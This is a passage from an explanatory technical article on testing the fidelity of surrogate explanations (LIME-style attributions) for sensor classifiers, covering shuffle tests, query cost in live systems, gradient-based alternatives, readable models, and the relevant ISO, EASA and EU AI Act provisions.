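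| Check | One stride | Two strides |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest coefficients | 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| R-squared on fresh inputs, overall | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| R-squared on fresh inputs with one to four segments off | 0.88 | −6.1 |
| R-squared that 95% of shuffled fits stay below | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Largest coefficient, limit for 95% of shuffled fits | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of a coefficient between seeds | 0.005 | 0.012 |
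| Output without the top-ranked segment | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Output without the top two segments | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average output without two random segments | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The system can show the explanation for the one-stride window, but not the one for the two-stride window. The two-stride explanation passes the shuffle test, hardly changes between seeds and ranks the right two segments highest, but close to the original window the surrogate's squared error is about seven times that of a constant guess. Someone reading a chart of the coefficients would think that removing one stride lowers the output by 0.375, when removing either one alone doesn't change it.

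The system should withhold that chart. It could instead report the results of four runs: 0.90 with both strides, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.15 with neither.

The surrogate underfits the two-stride window, so more queries would not help. On the one-stride window, a surrogate fitted to only 30 queries would overfit, with an R-squared of about 0.99 on its own sample but only around 0.5 on fresh inputs. The largest coefficient in a shuffled fit would typically be about 0.5, larger than either of the real ones. The system should withhold that explanation too, but the engineer can fix this one by running more queries.

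When the software withholds an explanation, it can still report the prediction, but it shouldn't keep trying new seeds until an explanation passes. If a bad explanation has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The engineer should also record the withheld cases, since they may include the unusual readings that most need investigating.

### The cost of the queries

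If one query takes 2 milliseconds, 1,000 queries take 2 seconds, during which a camera running at 10 frames a second records 20 frames. Repeating the explanation with 20 seeds takes 40 seconds, or 400 frames. Testing on 400 fresh inputs adds only 0.8 seconds, and the shuffle test adds no queries. Knab and colleagues point out that making the perturbed inputs and fitting the surrogate also take time. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring the total directly, for example as the average over 1,000 runs on stated hardware.

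A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in 2 seconds and more than half a kilometre in 40, so the scene has changed by the time the explanation is ready. Finishing the explanation before the next frame would leave 100 milliseconds, enough for 50 runs of the model: one to make the prediction and 49 to query it for the explanation. With 24 segments and 49 queries, chance alone would give an average R-squared of 0.50, so rushing an explanation for live use makes overfitting much more likely.

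Batching can shorten the wait because a graphics processor can run many inputs at once. If a batch of 100 takes 20 milliseconds instead of 200, 1,000 queries take 0.2 seconds, or two frames, and 20 seeds take 4 seconds. Batching helps more when a single input leaves most of the processor idle, which a small accelerometer classifier is more likely to do than a detector that reads full camera images. A large batch can delay the next real prediction if both use the same processor, so the prediction should have priority.

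Even with batching, a driver or machine operator shouldn't have to wait for an explanation before reacting to an alarm. A live system could explain only selected frames and use a method that needs fewer queries. The engineer can run the injected-fault test in advance, but passing it on typical recordings doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a new one. The system would still need to check each explanation on inputs close to the one it explains, and show no explanation if it ran out of time.

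In a review after an event, 40 seconds hardly matters, so engineers can run all the checks, add queries where the results are unclear and try several fill values. They can do this only if the system has stored the raw input, the exact version of the model and any settings used to prepare the data, not just a screenshot of the chart.

### Gradients and models that need no surrogate

For a neural network, an engineer can avoid the surrogate by computing the gradient, which shows how fast the output changes as each reading changes. This takes about one forward and one backward pass instead of 1,000 queries. A plain gradient uses no random masks, so it has no sampling error. But computing it requires access to the network's internals, and it isn't useful for a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

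A gradient also describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. In the two-stride window, weakening one stride slightly might not affect the output, because the other stride is enough. The gradient could then be close to zero for both strides, although the classifier depends on having at least one of them.

Other methods that use a network's internals also have weaknesses. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse map to the size of the input, so it may not locate a brief event precisely. The standard version also discards negative values, which would hide a segment that lowered the score. In Solís-Martín and colleagues' study of aircraft engines, Grad-CAM gave its best explanations with a different layer from the one image researchers commonly use.

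Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, keeping the total the same at every layer. As with KernelSHAP, a correct total doesn't show that each share is correct. This form of the shuffle test doesn't apply to methods like this because they have no surrogate to refit. Burger notes that they may also need different measures of fidelity. The injected-fault and removal tests still work.

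An alternative is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula. The same model makes the prediction and explains it, so the explanation always matches the prediction and requires no extra queries. But simple models may predict less well than neural networks, as Knab and colleagues note. They also need features that people understand. Sokol and Flach contrast a room's temperature with the squared sum of its temperature and height, which would mean little to most readers.

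A readable model can still mislead people when sensor channels rise and fall together. If the engine's two temperature probes always agree, a formula that subtracts points for heat at probe B can give the same scores as one that ignores B. Surrogates fitted to real readings have the same ambiguity. A readable model can also overfit its training data, and its explanation then accurately shows a rule that fits that data only by accident. The engineer should compare the readable model with a neural network on people or machines left out of both models' training data before choosing between them. If the readable model is nearly as accurate, there may be little reason to accept the extra risks of explaining the neural network with a surrogate.

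### Standards and law

The main standards and laws that might apply don't give engineers a ready-made test for surrogate explanations. For cars, the relevant specification is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO says in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so it asks each project to build its own argument that its AI is safe. The table of contents lists no clause on validating explanations, and a draft from August 2024 covered attention and saliency maps in an informative annex, which doesn't set requirements. A manufacturer that used LIME charts as safety evidence would still have to justify relying on them.

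The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) deals directly with explanations and includes a section on evaluating the component that produces them. It also defines "behavioural accuracy", a concept close to fidelity, which concerns how well the outcomes an explanation leads to agree with the system's actual decisions. It offers guidance on choosing methods but does not make validation a legal duty. It also allows ease of understanding to take priority over faithfulness to the system's inner workings in explanations for end users. That could suit a customer who wants to know what to change, but it would be risky for an engineer looking for a broken sensor.

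In a conference paper, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) recommends that organisations qualify AI-based tools, to a level that matches the risk, if they rely on the output for safety-related work without independently verifying it. Tools whose output they fully verify may not need qualification. If this recommendation covers explanation software, a mechanic who replaces a flow meter because of a LIME chart would need a qualified tool, while one who first tests the meter on a bench might not.

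EASA's concept papers also cover explainability, but they are guidance. The agency published a proposed third issue in June 2026. Its detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act, were still a proposal in September 2026. That month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

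The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. It also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but it does not specify how to test whether an attribution is faithful to the model. For aircraft and cars, the Act's requirements mostly take effect through sector-specific laws, and EASA's proposed specifications are part of that process.

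The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation law to simplify how the AI rules take effect. New rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), so a company should check its duties against the amended text instead of the 2024 version.
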